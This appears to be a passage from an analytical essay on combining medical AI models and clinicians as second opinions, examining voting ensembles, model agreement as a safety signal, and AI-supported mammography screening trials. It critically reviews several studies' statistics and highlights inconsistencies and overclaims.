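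The largest claim comes from a vendor testing its own product. Sully.ai, a clinical AI company, built a system called the Consensus Mechanism, which Kumthekar, Tilley and colleagues (2025), in *Second Opinion Matters*, describe as follows:

1. A language model reads the question and decides which medical specialties are relevant.
2. Other models answer separately, each in the role of one specialist, and give every possible answer a probability.
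3. Software combines the probabilities with a weighted geometric mean, in which an answer that one specialist considers almost impossible loses much of its support. It then adds a bonus for answers that rank highly with several specialists.
4. A final model reads the specialists' reasoning and the combined probabilities, and chooses an answer.

On 500 questions from MedXpertQA, a difficult medical test, the system got 61.2% right, while OpenAI's o3 model, at its high reasoning setting, got 53.0%. The gap of about 41 questions is probably too large to be due to chance. Kumthekar and colleagues don't name the models inside the system, so it's unclear whether o3 was its best member, or a member at all. They also don't report results for a plain vote of the same models or for one model put through all four steps. Without those comparisons, the gain could come from the extra computation and instructions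 as easily as from combining different models. The paper also doesn't describe a separate set of questions for adjusting the weights and the bonus.

The paper's one full example doesn't show an advantage over voting. It concerns a man with a suspected blood clot in his leg four days after brain surgery. Two of the four specialists chose the correct treatment, a filter in the large vein that leads to the heart. The other two chose different blood thinners, so a vote would also have picked the filter.

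The competing models' scores also vary between tables. On MedQA, based on the US medical licensing exam, o3 scores 92.2% in one of the paper's tables and 94.0% in another, so the system's lead is either 4.6 or 2.8 points. On MedMCQA, based on Indian entrance exams, the paper's main table gives the system 94.2% and o3 91.5%, a lead of 2.7 points. *The Consensus Mechanism*, the company's white paper (Kumthekar and Patel, 2025), gives 91.4% and 82.3%, a lead of 9.1 points. The system may well be better than any of its members, but these results don't establish that.

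### When combining helps

Gains are more likely when the members are about equally good. *PersianMedQA* (2025), a test of medical questions in Persian and English, includes six votes that differ in how closely matched their members are. The third column is calculated from the published figures. Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download.

| Models voting | Accuracy of the vote | Best member's lead over the average member | Vote compared with best member |
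|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 73.7% | 2.5 points | +3.3 points |
| Three best overall | 83.4% | 2.3 points | +0.3 points |
| Five best overall | 83.1% | 4.2 points | −0.1 points |
| Three Claude models | 77.7% | 9.4 points | −0.1 points |
| Three Google models | 79.5% | 9.6 points | −2.9 points |
| Three GPT models | 80.3% | 12.7 points | −2.8 points |

The paper attributes the pattern to variety among the models, since models from one family gained nothing by voting together. But those groups also combined one strong model with much weaker ones, which could prevent a gain even if the models made quite different mistakes. In the two votes that did gain, the best member was only slightly ahead of the rest. Similar strength isn't enough by itself, because the three best models overall were also close and gained almost nothing.

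For averaged scores, a simple formula shows how strength and overlap interact. Call the gap between a model's average score for ill patients and for healthy ones, divided by the typical variation within each group, its separation. Suppose a hospital puts two models' scores on the same scale and averages them. Let r be the weaker model's separation divided by the stronger one's, and ρ the correlation between their scores among patients with the same true status. If the scores follow bell curves, the average beats the stronger model only when:

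ρ < (1 + r)²/2 − 1

| Weaker model's separation, relative to the stronger | Averaging helps if the correlation is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.81 |
| 75% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.13 |

Averaging two equally good models improves on either one unless their scores are perfectly correlated. Adding a model with half the separation of its partner helps only if the two are nearly independent, which medical models seldom are. The strongest and weakest DREAM members at UCLA had AUCs of 0.828 and 0.768, which means the weaker model had about 0.77 times the separation of the stronger. A plain average of the two would beat the stronger model only if their correlation were below about 0.57.

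Stacking can combine two unequal models successfully by giving the weaker one little weight, but fitting the weights requires many patients whose data weren't used to train the models. The DREAM weights came from about 60,000 women, only 669 of whom had cancer. They still produced a small gain at UCLA, though Hsu and colleagues note that UCLA's images resembled the earlier data in coming from Hologic machines. A hospital with another make of machine might need to refit the weights, and few hospitals have several hundred confirmed cancers available for this. If its models are about equally accurate, the hospital can instead average them with equal weights, which in theory are the best weights for two equally strong models.

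## Whether agreement among models is safe to act on

Even if an ensemble barely outperforms its best member, agreement among its members might still show which answers a hospital can accept without a clinician's review. To test this, it helps to know the share of cases on which the models agree, the error rate in those cases, and how often each model is right when they disagree. If a model is just as accurate when another contradicts it, their agreement adds no information about whether that model is right.

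### What "consensus accuracy" counts

*Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* tested ChatGPT (GPT-4) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both since superseded, on 234 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public Stanford collection. Each model answered 1 if it detected any of 13 listed findings and 0 otherwise. The system accepted an answer when software scored the two outputs as at least 95% similar. Because each answer was a single digit, the two in effect had to match.

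Of 234 images, ChatGPT was right on 147 (62.8%) and Claude on 180 (76.9%). The models agreed on 170 images (72.6% coverage), and the study reports a consensus accuracy of 77.6% on those. Claude's accuracy covers all 234 images, so the slightly higher consensus figure does not show an improvement on Claude. Of the 170 accepted answers, 38 (22.4%) were wrong.

On the agreed images, Claude's accuracy was also 77.6%, because two models that give the same answer are right or wrong together. On the other 64 images, Claude was right 48 times, or 75%. Claude was therefore less than three percentage points more likely to be right when ChatGPT agreed with it. Referring the 64 disagreements to an expert would have exposed 16 of Claude's 54 errors, compared with about 15 for 64 images chosen at random. Neither model was accurate enough to be useful, since always giving the more common answer would have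 been right on 196 images, or 83.8%.

The researchers then gave the models 50 of the images together with synthetic clinical notes, and consensus accuracy rose to 91.3% (42 of 46 agreed cases). But software had written the notes from the reference labels, with a phrase for each finding that was present or absent. A model could get every case right by reading the note alone, so the result is weak evidence of how well the models read X-rays.

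The 91.3% also seems to be a mistake, because it requires both models to have been right on 42 cases, and Claude was right on only 38 of the 50. ChatGPT was right on 42, and the models disagreed on four. These totals fit together if ChatGPT was right on all four disagreements and both models were right on 38 of the 46 cases where they agreed. Consensus accuracy would then be 82.6%, and the error rate among agreed cases would be 17.4% instead of 8.7%. The labels are also inconsistent, since the results list 38 positive cases among the 234 images but 39 among the 50 drawn from them.

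### Which agreed answers are wrong

Agreement was much more informative in a test on bone X-rays. In *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs*, Jones Ortega, Memon and colleagues (2026) paired EfficientNet-B3, which classifies the whole image, with YOLOv8s-seg, which outlines suspected tumours. The system gave an answer only when both models found a tumour or neither did. The team set the thresholds on 600 images and tested the pair on 750 others.

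The networks agreed on 605 images, a coverage of 80.7%, and 6.4% of the agreed answers were wrong. YOLOv8s-seg was right on 93.6% of the agreed images but only 59% of the other 145, so here disagreement was a real warning. The published percentages also make it possible to separate the two kinds of agreement:

| Networks' answers | X-rays | Tumour present | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "no tumour" | 341 | 37 | 10.9% |
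| Both "tumour" | 264 | 262 | 0.8% |
| Different | 145 | 85 | no answer given |

Almost all the errors the two networks agreed on were missed tumours, four of them malignant. The networks missed 77 and 82 of the 384 tumours, and 37 tumours were missed by both. If the misses had been independent, the overlap would have been about 16. Their false alarms overlapped no more than chance would predict. Both networks had more trouble with small tumours, which probably explains part of the overlap in misses. EfficientNet-B3 detected 62.5% of the small tumours and 92.6% of the large ones.

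About half of the test images showed a tumour, far more than in ordinary practice. If only 1% of patients had one and the networks performed equally well, about one in 850 agreed negatives would be a missed tumour. About 44% of agreed positives would be false alarms, although that estimate rests on just two cases. The miss rate among agreed negatives would be much lower than in the test, but the networks would still jointly miss 9.6% of all tumours, so a hospital needs to know both figures.

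These results may be somewhat too optimistic. Jones Ortega and colleagues had no patient identifiers, so they could not rule out that X-rays of the same person appeared in both the training and test images.

### Strong agreement on a wrong answer

A hospital could require agreement among many more models. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 language models on 169 multiple-choice radiology questions without images. Each model answered every question twice, once from the question alone and once with a background report. A separate AI system compiled the reports by searching Radiopaedia in several steps, which is called agentic retrieval. Every model received the same report for a given question.

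With the reports, the average share of models that answered correctly rose from 74% to 81%, and the median share that chose the most popular answer rose from 85% to 97%. Agreement on a correct answer increased for 95 questions, and agreement on a wrong answer increased for 11. The number of questions on which the most popular answer was wrong rose from 16 to 20, but the paper's tables conflict. They list one question as having a wrong majority even though 31 of the 34 models answered it correctly.

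The team also looked for questions on which at least 80% of the models gave the same answer but fewer than 40% were right. They found one without the reports and three with them. On one of those three, 28 models chose the same wrong answer and none chose the right one.

The paper doesn't report coverage for a rule that accepts any answer with 80% support, but its other figures imply that the rule would accept an answer in about 51% of cases without the reports and 74% with them. About 1% and 2% of the accepted answers, respectively, would be wrong. These rates are low, but they reflect one error without the reports and three with them, which is too few to show that the reports made agreement less safe. Running 34 models on every case would also be expensive, and smaller groups may do worse. In SaFE-Scale, groups of three models unanimously chose a wrong answer on about 6% of radiology questions.

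Farajiamiri and colleagues report that 72% of 572 incorrect outputs were of moderate or high clinical severity. But the test contained exactly 572 wrong options, three for each of 104 questions and four for each of the other 65. The models gave 1,477 wrong answers without the reports and 1,082 with them. The 72% therefore appears to describe the wrong options in the test, regardless of how often the models chose them.

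The severity ratings are also unreliable. Two radiologists and a senior trainee rated each option separately, and their agreement was barely better than chance (Fleiss' kappa of 0.02, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The study therefore can't establish how dangerous the models' shared mistakes would be.

### Vote share as a measure of confidence

A hospital could treat the share of votes for an answer as a measure of confidence in it, instead of setting one cut-off. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, using 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean medical society's online quizzes. They asked each model the same question 20 times and counted its answers as votes, which is a weaker check than asking 20 separately trained models. They accepted each model's most common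 answer in every case (100% coverage), and 28% to 53% of those answers were wrong, depending on the model.

Vote share separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.79 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.74 for GPT-5, 0.67 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4o. But vote share was a poor estimate of the chance that an answer was right, differing from accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and 41 for GPT-4o. A doctor who read a 90% vote as a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis could be badly misled.

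Han and colleagues did better with a score that combined vote share with each model's stated confidence, reaching an AUC of 0.83 for Gemini 3 Pro. But they devised the score after seeing the data and have not yet tested it on other cases. Repetition was also slow, as GPT-5 took an average of 29 minutes per case to produce 20 answers.

Checking whether answers agree works best when a model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. In *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026) asked open-weight models each question ten times. Disagreement among the answers detected errors with an AUC of 0.73 on LongHealth, a set of questions about long patient records. The AUC was only 0.56 when the models predicted what would happen to patients after an emergency department visit, such as whether they would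 be admitted.

On LongHealth, the models agreed with themselves 94% of the time when they were right and 77% when they were wrong. On the emergency department task, the figures were 83% and 79%, so consistency hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Accepting only the more consistent half of the answers raised accuracy by 10.2 points on LongHealth and 4.3 on the emergency department task. Eryılmaz and colleagues conclude that such signals should be used to triage answers, but never to certify them as correct.

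### Seven models and an invented symptom

The boldest claim for agreement concerns medical terms that language models make up. ICT&health's *Seven-AI voting system reduces medical hallucinations* (2026) reports that a voting system from Binghamton University produced no hallucinations in more than 10,000 experiments. The university suggests the method could also reduce or eliminate fabricated legal citations.

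The underlying work, Hamed and Rocha (2026), in *Protocol for evaluating ChatGPT in biomedical association generation and verification*, tested something narrower. ChatGPT generated 10,000 links between diseases and symptoms, often in everyday language. The system then tried to match each symptom to an entry in the Symptom Ontology, a standard vocabulary that gives every symptom an identifier:

1. Software found the 30 entries closest in meaning to ChatGPT's term.
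2. Seven open-weight language models each picked the best match from those 30.
3. The entry with the most votes became the official match.

At least four models agreed on 76.85% of the terms, and two or three agreed on the rest. Hamed and Rocha conclude that the method "reduced hallucination to zero", meaning that every term received a match. But the models selected from a list of genuine entries, so the winning entry was almost certain to be genuine, whether or not it was the right one. All seven were also given the same list, so none could select the right entry if it was missing.

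The paper prints 20 of the matches that received only two or three votes, and several are doubtful. The models matched "frequent pneumothorax" (a repeatedly collapsed lung) to a type of chest pain, and "copper glycosylation deficit" to memory impairment. They also matched "copper-coloredwillappearinjson", a garbled scrap of computer output, to "darkening of skin". The vote failed to filter out this invented term and mapped it to a real symptom, which hides the error.

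Hamed and Rocha looked up the identifiers and labels for these 20 matches by hand and describe the matches as correct. They did not have clinicians score a sample of the 10,000, so the error rate among agreed terms is unknown, even for those with four or more votes. The vote also did not test whether the disease causes the symptom.

### How many agreed cases a hospital must check

Before a hospital leaves cases unreviewed because the models agree they are negative, it needs an upper limit on how many of those results are wrong. It would have to draw a random sample of these cases, establish each patient's true condition and count the misses. Even if the sample contained no misses, the true miss rate could still be above zero.

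If the true miss rate is p, the probability of finding no misses among n agreed negatives is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is very close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a hospital checks 3,000 agreed negatives and finds no misses, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Each miss it does find increases the number of cases it needs:

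| Upper limit to establish | Cases needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

A hospital should plan for more than the minimum number of cases, because even a fairly safe system will usually produce a miss or two. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit in the second row, the chance of finding no misses in 3,000 cases is only 22%.

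Whether 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how common the disease is. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, 100 of whom were ill, two models with independent errors agreed that about 8,000 were healthy. At a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, eight of those 8,000 would be ill, or 8% of everyone with the disease.

A hospital can measure that second figure, the share of ill patients whom the models all call healthy, more cheaply by running the models on past patients with a confirmed diagnosis. If it tests 300 such patients and the models never all call one healthy, the rule of three gives an upper 95% confidence limit of 1% for that share. In the bone-tumour study, the share was 9.6% (95% confidence interval about 7% to 13%). But these are all patients whose disease someone found, so the sample should include some whose first scan a doctor read as normal and whose disease came to light later. Even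 then, this test can't replace checking patients whom the models agree are healthy.

The clinician who rereads the scans can also miss disease. If they would notice only half of the models' misses, finding none in 3,000 cases shows only that the true rate is at most 1 in 500, rather than 1 in 1,000. Follow-up can reveal some of the misses the clinician overlooks, but it may take months or years.

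Collecting enough cases is feasible for a common scan. The Stockholm study of bleeding detectors produced 3,517 unanimous negatives, but it did not include the further review needed to find what share of them were missed bleeds. A hospital that did this review would have to repeat it after a vendor updated a model, and would need a separate sample for each make of scanner if the models performed differently on them.

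## Whether a clinician is a better check than another model

A clinician seems well suited to give a second opinion because they are likely to misdiagnose different patients than a model does. A radiologist can compare a mammogram with earlier ones and look up the woman's history and symptoms, which many image models cannot do. But clinicians' time is scarce, and a clinician who has already seen the model's answer may go along with it. Most of the evidence comes from breast screening, because many countries had two people read every mammogram before AI was introduced and could test what happened when software replaced one of them.

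### Two readers and an arbitration

In double reading, two people each decide whether a mammogram looks abnormal. If both call it normal, the woman gets a negative result. At the Stockholm hospital studied in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023), a mammogram that either reader calls abnormal goes to a consensus discussion, where two radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for further tests. British centres call this step arbitration. Some arbitrate only when the readers disagree, and others arbitrate every mammogram that either reader wants to recall.

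Double reading therefore starts with an any-positive rule and then has people remove false alarms in a consensus discussion. In Dembrower and colleagues' study, two radiologists flagged 4,104 of 55,581 mammograms, the discussions cut this to 1,629 recalls, and 250 of the recalled women had cancer.

Human readers are not always independent of each other either. In four of the five British screening services covered by *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the second reader could see the first reader's decision. In Stockholm, by contrast, neither radiologist saw the other's reading.

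### One radiologist and one model

Salim, Wåhlin and colleagues (2020) made an early comparison in *External Evaluation of 3 Commercial Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Independent Assessment*, using past mammograms of 8,805 women in Sweden. When either the best algorithm or the first radiologist could flag a mammogram, the pair found 88.6% of the cancers at a specificity of 93.0%. No other combination they tested was more sensitive. Their abstract does not name the pairs of algorithms they tested or give their specificities, so the result shows that a radiologist was a good partner for the best algorithm, but not how much worse a second algorithm would have been.

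The DREAM ensemble also gained more from a radiologist than from further algorithms, but the radiologists in Schaffter and colleagues' study were already much more accurate than any algorithm. How much a partner helps depends on both its accuracy and its independence, and few studies separate the two. The Stockholm bleeding detectors also differed widely in how many of the first doctor's misses they caught.

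Dembrower and colleagues took the product that had come first in a comparison of three, Lunit's Insight MMG, into a prospective trial called ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists and the software read every mammogram separately, and a flag from any of the three led to a consensus discussion. The team could then work out what each combination of first readers would have found in the same women:

| First readers | Sent to consensus | Recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalled women with cancer |
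|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 | 15.3% |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 | 16.8% |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 | 15.7% |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 | 28.6% |

Replacing the second radiologist with AI raised the number of cancers found by 4% (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%) and lowered recalls by 4%. The AI flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists had passed as normal but missed eight that only the second radiologist had flagged, for a net gain of 11.

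"AI alone" is a misleading label, because two radiologists still discussed every mammogram the software flagged, and they knew how their colleagues had read it. If no radiologist had read the mammograms first, the discussions might have gone differently, so the fall in recalls from 1,629 to 861 is less certain than it looks.

Replacing one of the two radiologists with AI saves one reading per woman but adds about 1,560 consensus discussions per 100,000 women. Even if each discussion takes as much time as five readings, the pessimistic case Dembrower and colleagues consider, total workload falls by about 39%. Keeping both radiologists and adding AI raises workload by about 7%.

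The trial used one make of mammography machine at one hospital, and Lunit paid part of the cost. The hospital evidently found the results persuasive. Karolinska Institutet (2023) reports that an AI-supported radiologist has assessed its screening mammograms since June 2023.

### Other ways to add a model

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with about 1.03 million screening examinations, including ScreenTrustCAD. Where AI replaced one reader, programmes found about as many cancers as before (ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.05). Recalls rose by 12% on average, but the studies varied so much that the true average could be anything from a 10% fall to a 39% rise.

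Triage, in which the model's score determines how many people read a mammogram, had more consistent results. In some versions, nobody reads the mammograms with the lowest scores. Triage found as many cancers as double reading and reduced recalls by 11%, and most of the triage studies cut first readings by 44% to 70%. However, if the model scores a cancer as very low risk, only one person may read that mammogram, or nobody. Most of the 13 studies were simulations on past data, and only seven checked a cancer registry for women whom screening had cleared, so the pooled figures could leave out some missed cancers.

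In two of the simulations, replacing a reader with AI roughly quadrupled the number of arbitrations. Sossavi and colleagues' table lists a 21% fall in arbitrations for ScreenTrustCAD, but the trial reported a 21% rise.

One study in the analysis applied the any-positive rule without arbitration to 17,884 examinations at a German centre. Flagging a woman if either the software or one radiologist was suspicious raised the flagged share from 13.36% to 25.45%, while the number of cancers found stayed at 115. According to the footnotes, the flagged count is the maximum possible number of recalls, because the study did not simulate a consensus discussion. The local population was also unusual, with many subtle cancers, many women with dense breasts, and some women whom the centre had to recall regardless of the mammogram, for instance because of a lump. A Turkish study that applied the same rule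 recalled 6.1% of women, compared with 6.3% under double reading, though its researchers chose the software's threshold after seeing the results.

### How arbitrators treat a model's flag

A second opinion helps only if someone acts on it. Subtracting one row of the ScreenTrustCAD table from another shows what happened to mammograms that only one of the three readers had flagged:

| Only reader to flag the mammogram | Flags | Recalled after discussion | Cancers found |
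|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,898 | 87 (4.6%) | 19 |
| Second radiologist | 1,030 | 160 (15.5%) | 8 |

The consensus radiologists were more than three times as likely to recall a woman flagged only by the second radiologist as one flagged only by the software. Yet 22% of the women they recalled on the software's flag alone had cancer, compared with 5% of those they recalled on the second radiologist's alone. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that the consensus radiologists were more inclined to dismiss the software's flag because they knew two colleagues had found nothing. The software may also have raised more false alarms that were easy to recognise. Follow-up should help decide between these explanations, because some of the women whose flags the radiologists dismissed may later develop cancer.

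Two studies of Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service, both published in March 2026, have long follow-up. They count a cancer as missed if it was found within 39 months of the mammogram. These cancers include interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screen, and cancers found at the next round three years later. Their sensitivities are therefore much lower than those in most screening studies.

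*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation* compared the software with the first human reader on the mammograms of 115,973 women. The software flagged 54.1% of the cancers, or 9.33 per 1,000 women, with a specificity of 94.3%. The reader flagged 43.7%, or 7.54 per 1,000, with a specificity of 95.2%. The software also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, but it marked the exact location in only 58% of those. In a simulation, a human reader paired with the software caught 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but failed to catch 40 that the two readers had found.

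Most of that advantage disappeared when people arbitrated. For *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 readers working in pairs arbitrated 8,732 cases from two London centres. The table gives the share of each group of cancers that was flagged before arbitration and still recalled after it:

| | Two human readers, before | Two human readers, after | Reader and AI, before | Reader and AI, after |
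|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at this screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next round (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the pair with AI flagged more than twice as many of the interval and next-round cancers as the two human readers. Afterwards it was only slightly ahead, and the study concludes that using AI as the second reader did not lead to earlier detection. Across all cancers, sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% with two human readers, which met the study's standard for being no worse.

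The arbitrators overruled the software on 93 women who did have cancer. In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Google's own summary of the two studies, Xi and Golden (2026) take this as a reason to work on trust and on explaining the software's output. But trust was only part of the problem. Experts had recorded the cancer's true location for 84 of the women, and in 36 of them the software had marked the wrong place. In another 20 it had marked the cancer but also drawn boxes elsewhere. The arbitrators could also often check earlier mammograms, which the software did not use, and an area that has not changed for three years looks less suspicious.

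If the arbitrators had trusted the software more, they would also have accepted more of its false positives. They correctly overruled it on 2,307 women without cancer, about 25 for every cancer they wrongly dismissed. More than 90% of the cases they arbitrated were cancer-free.

The London figures also suggest that a doctor and a model miss many of the same cancers. The software flagged about 61% of the cancers at these two centres, and the software and first reader together flagged 65.4%. So the first reader caught only about a tenth of the cancers that the software missed, although first readers across all five services caught 44% of cancers overall. Some of the cancers had probably not yet formed or become visible at the time of the mammogram, so neither a doctor nor software could have found them. But a hospital that assumed the doctor's misses were independent of the software's would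 greatly overestimate how many extra cancers the doctor would catch.

### Resetting the threshold at live sites

A human reader can adjust to a new mammography machine, but someone has to adjust a model's threshold. Google's team ran its system silently at 12 London screening sites in the winter of 2023–24, using thresholds set on data from about 2016. At one of the two screening services, the system flagged 11.3% of women for recall, compared with 3.8% for the first reader. At the other, the figures were 12.3% and 5.3%. The system still ranked mammograms as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 for each breast, but its scores had shifted, partly because the mammography machines were newer.

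After about two weeks the team raised the thresholds, aiming to keep the software's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's. The software's rate was then 6.7% at one service but still 10% at the other, compared with 4.7% for the first reader at both. The team had to rely on recall rates because it did not yet know which women had cancer. Recall rates can show that a threshold is producing too many flags, but not whether the software is flagging the right women.

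In the London arbitration study, AI raised the number of arbitrations by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that already arbitrated every recall. The software could not process 8.7% of cases, including those of women with breast implants, so two people would still have to read those cases.

### Groups of doctors and language models

Outside screening, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of mixed groups of doctors and models, in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They combined doctors' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with those of five language models. The mixed groups were more accurate than single doctors, single models, groups of doctors and groups of models.

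Zöller and colleagues attribute the gain to doctors and models making different errors. When the models missed the right diagnosis, doctors often named it. This fits Littlewood and Miller's case for combining methods that tend to fail on different patients. It is also the best evidence that a clinician can add something that another language model doesn't. But the models have since been superseded, and more accurate models leave fewer mistakes for doctors to correct. The study also used written cases, so nobody had to examine a patient or decide what to ask.

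The doctors in that study also answered without seeing the models' diagnoses, and software combined the answers afterwards. When doctors consult a model themselves, the final answers can lose much of its accuracy. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only their usual resources, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Most of the doctors who could consult it evidently did not adopt its better answers.

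### What changes when the clinician sees the answer first

Clinicians can also adopt a model's answer when it is worse than their own. In 2023 Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues published a trial in *JAMA* in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases. When the researchers showed them predictions from a deliberately biased model, their accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower than without AI. Explaining the predictions did not significantly reduce the harm, so arbitrators may need more than explanations to judge a model's flags.

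A clinician who follows the model repeats its errors. Suppose a doctor and a model each miss 10% of cancers independently, and a flag from either is enough for a recall. Together they miss 1%. Now suppose the doctor sees the model's answer first and, half the time, gives up a correct suspicion because the model found nothing. The doctor would have caught 90% of the cancers the model misses, but now catches only 45%. The pair misses 5.5% of all cancers, the same as two models that each miss 10% and have an error correlation of 0.5.

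Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, observed this kind of shift with the same Lunit product that ScreenTrustCAD used. Three radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and at least six weeks later with its scores and markings on the screen. This table gives the results after consensus discussion, except for the last row, which gives the software's own flags:

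| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

On both measures, the radiologists' results moved closer to the software's. They detected 16 cancers they had missed without the software but missed 39 they had previously detected. The more experienced reader changed the rating of 102 mammograms from abnormal to normal, including 32 from women with cancer, and of only four from normal to abnormal. The radiologists more readily dismissed subtle signs, such as a distortion in the tissue, than calcium deposits.

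The setting exaggerates both changes. Half of the women had cancer, compared with about one in 200 in ordinary screening, and the radiologists seem to have responded by flagging far more mammograms than usual in the session without AI. The software's threshold was still set for ordinary screening. The AI session also always came second. In a real programme, the fall in false alarms might be worth more than the loss in sensitivity, but a hospital that adds AI to find more cancer could find less.

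Recording the clinician's reading before revealing the model's answer prevents this. The model can then add flags but cannot remove the clinician's unnoticed, because any disagreement goes to arbitration. ScreenTrustCAD worked this way, as did the screening programme in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), where radiologists saw the software's results only at the consensus meeting.

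Reading independently of the AI takes more time. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, double reading took an average of 21 seconds per mammogram without AI and 13 seconds with it, excluding the time to write up findings. At that rate, reading without AI would add about 220 hours to a programme's workload per 100,000 women. Independent readings also produce more disagreements for someone to settle. Blinding protects only the first reading, since the arbitrators in Stockholm and London saw the software's answer and mostly dismissed it.

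Showing the AI's answer early does not always reduce detection. Sossavi and colleagues cite PRAIM, a nationwide German study in which cancer detection was 17.6% higher when radiologists worked with AI support. The recall rate did not change, and the median reading time fell from 67 to 39 seconds. The software's display and threshold may matter as much as when the radiologist sees its results.

### Effects on patients

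Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. Interval cancers are a better guide, since they include cancers that screening missed and that later caused symptoms. ScreenTrustCAD cannot compare interval cancers between its strategies, because every woman had all three readings and a flag from any of them counted. The Google studies used past mammograms or ran the AI silently, so they did not affect anyone's care.

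The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see the software's markings on mammograms that scored 8 or more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening reduced reading workload by 44% and detected 29% more cancers.

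*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) reports the final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of nearly a fifth. The upper end is just within the 20% rise the trial allowed for AI to count as no worse. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is correct about the count, but chance could easily explain the difference.

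Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones, though these counts are only descriptive. The trial has not reported whether fewer women died.

MASAI compared radiologists supported by one model with radiologists working without AI, so it did not test replacing the radiologist with a second model. No comparable trial appears to have followed patients whose results depended on one model checking another. The evidence for those checks is their accuracy on past cases and exam questions, where the answers did not affect anyone's treatment.
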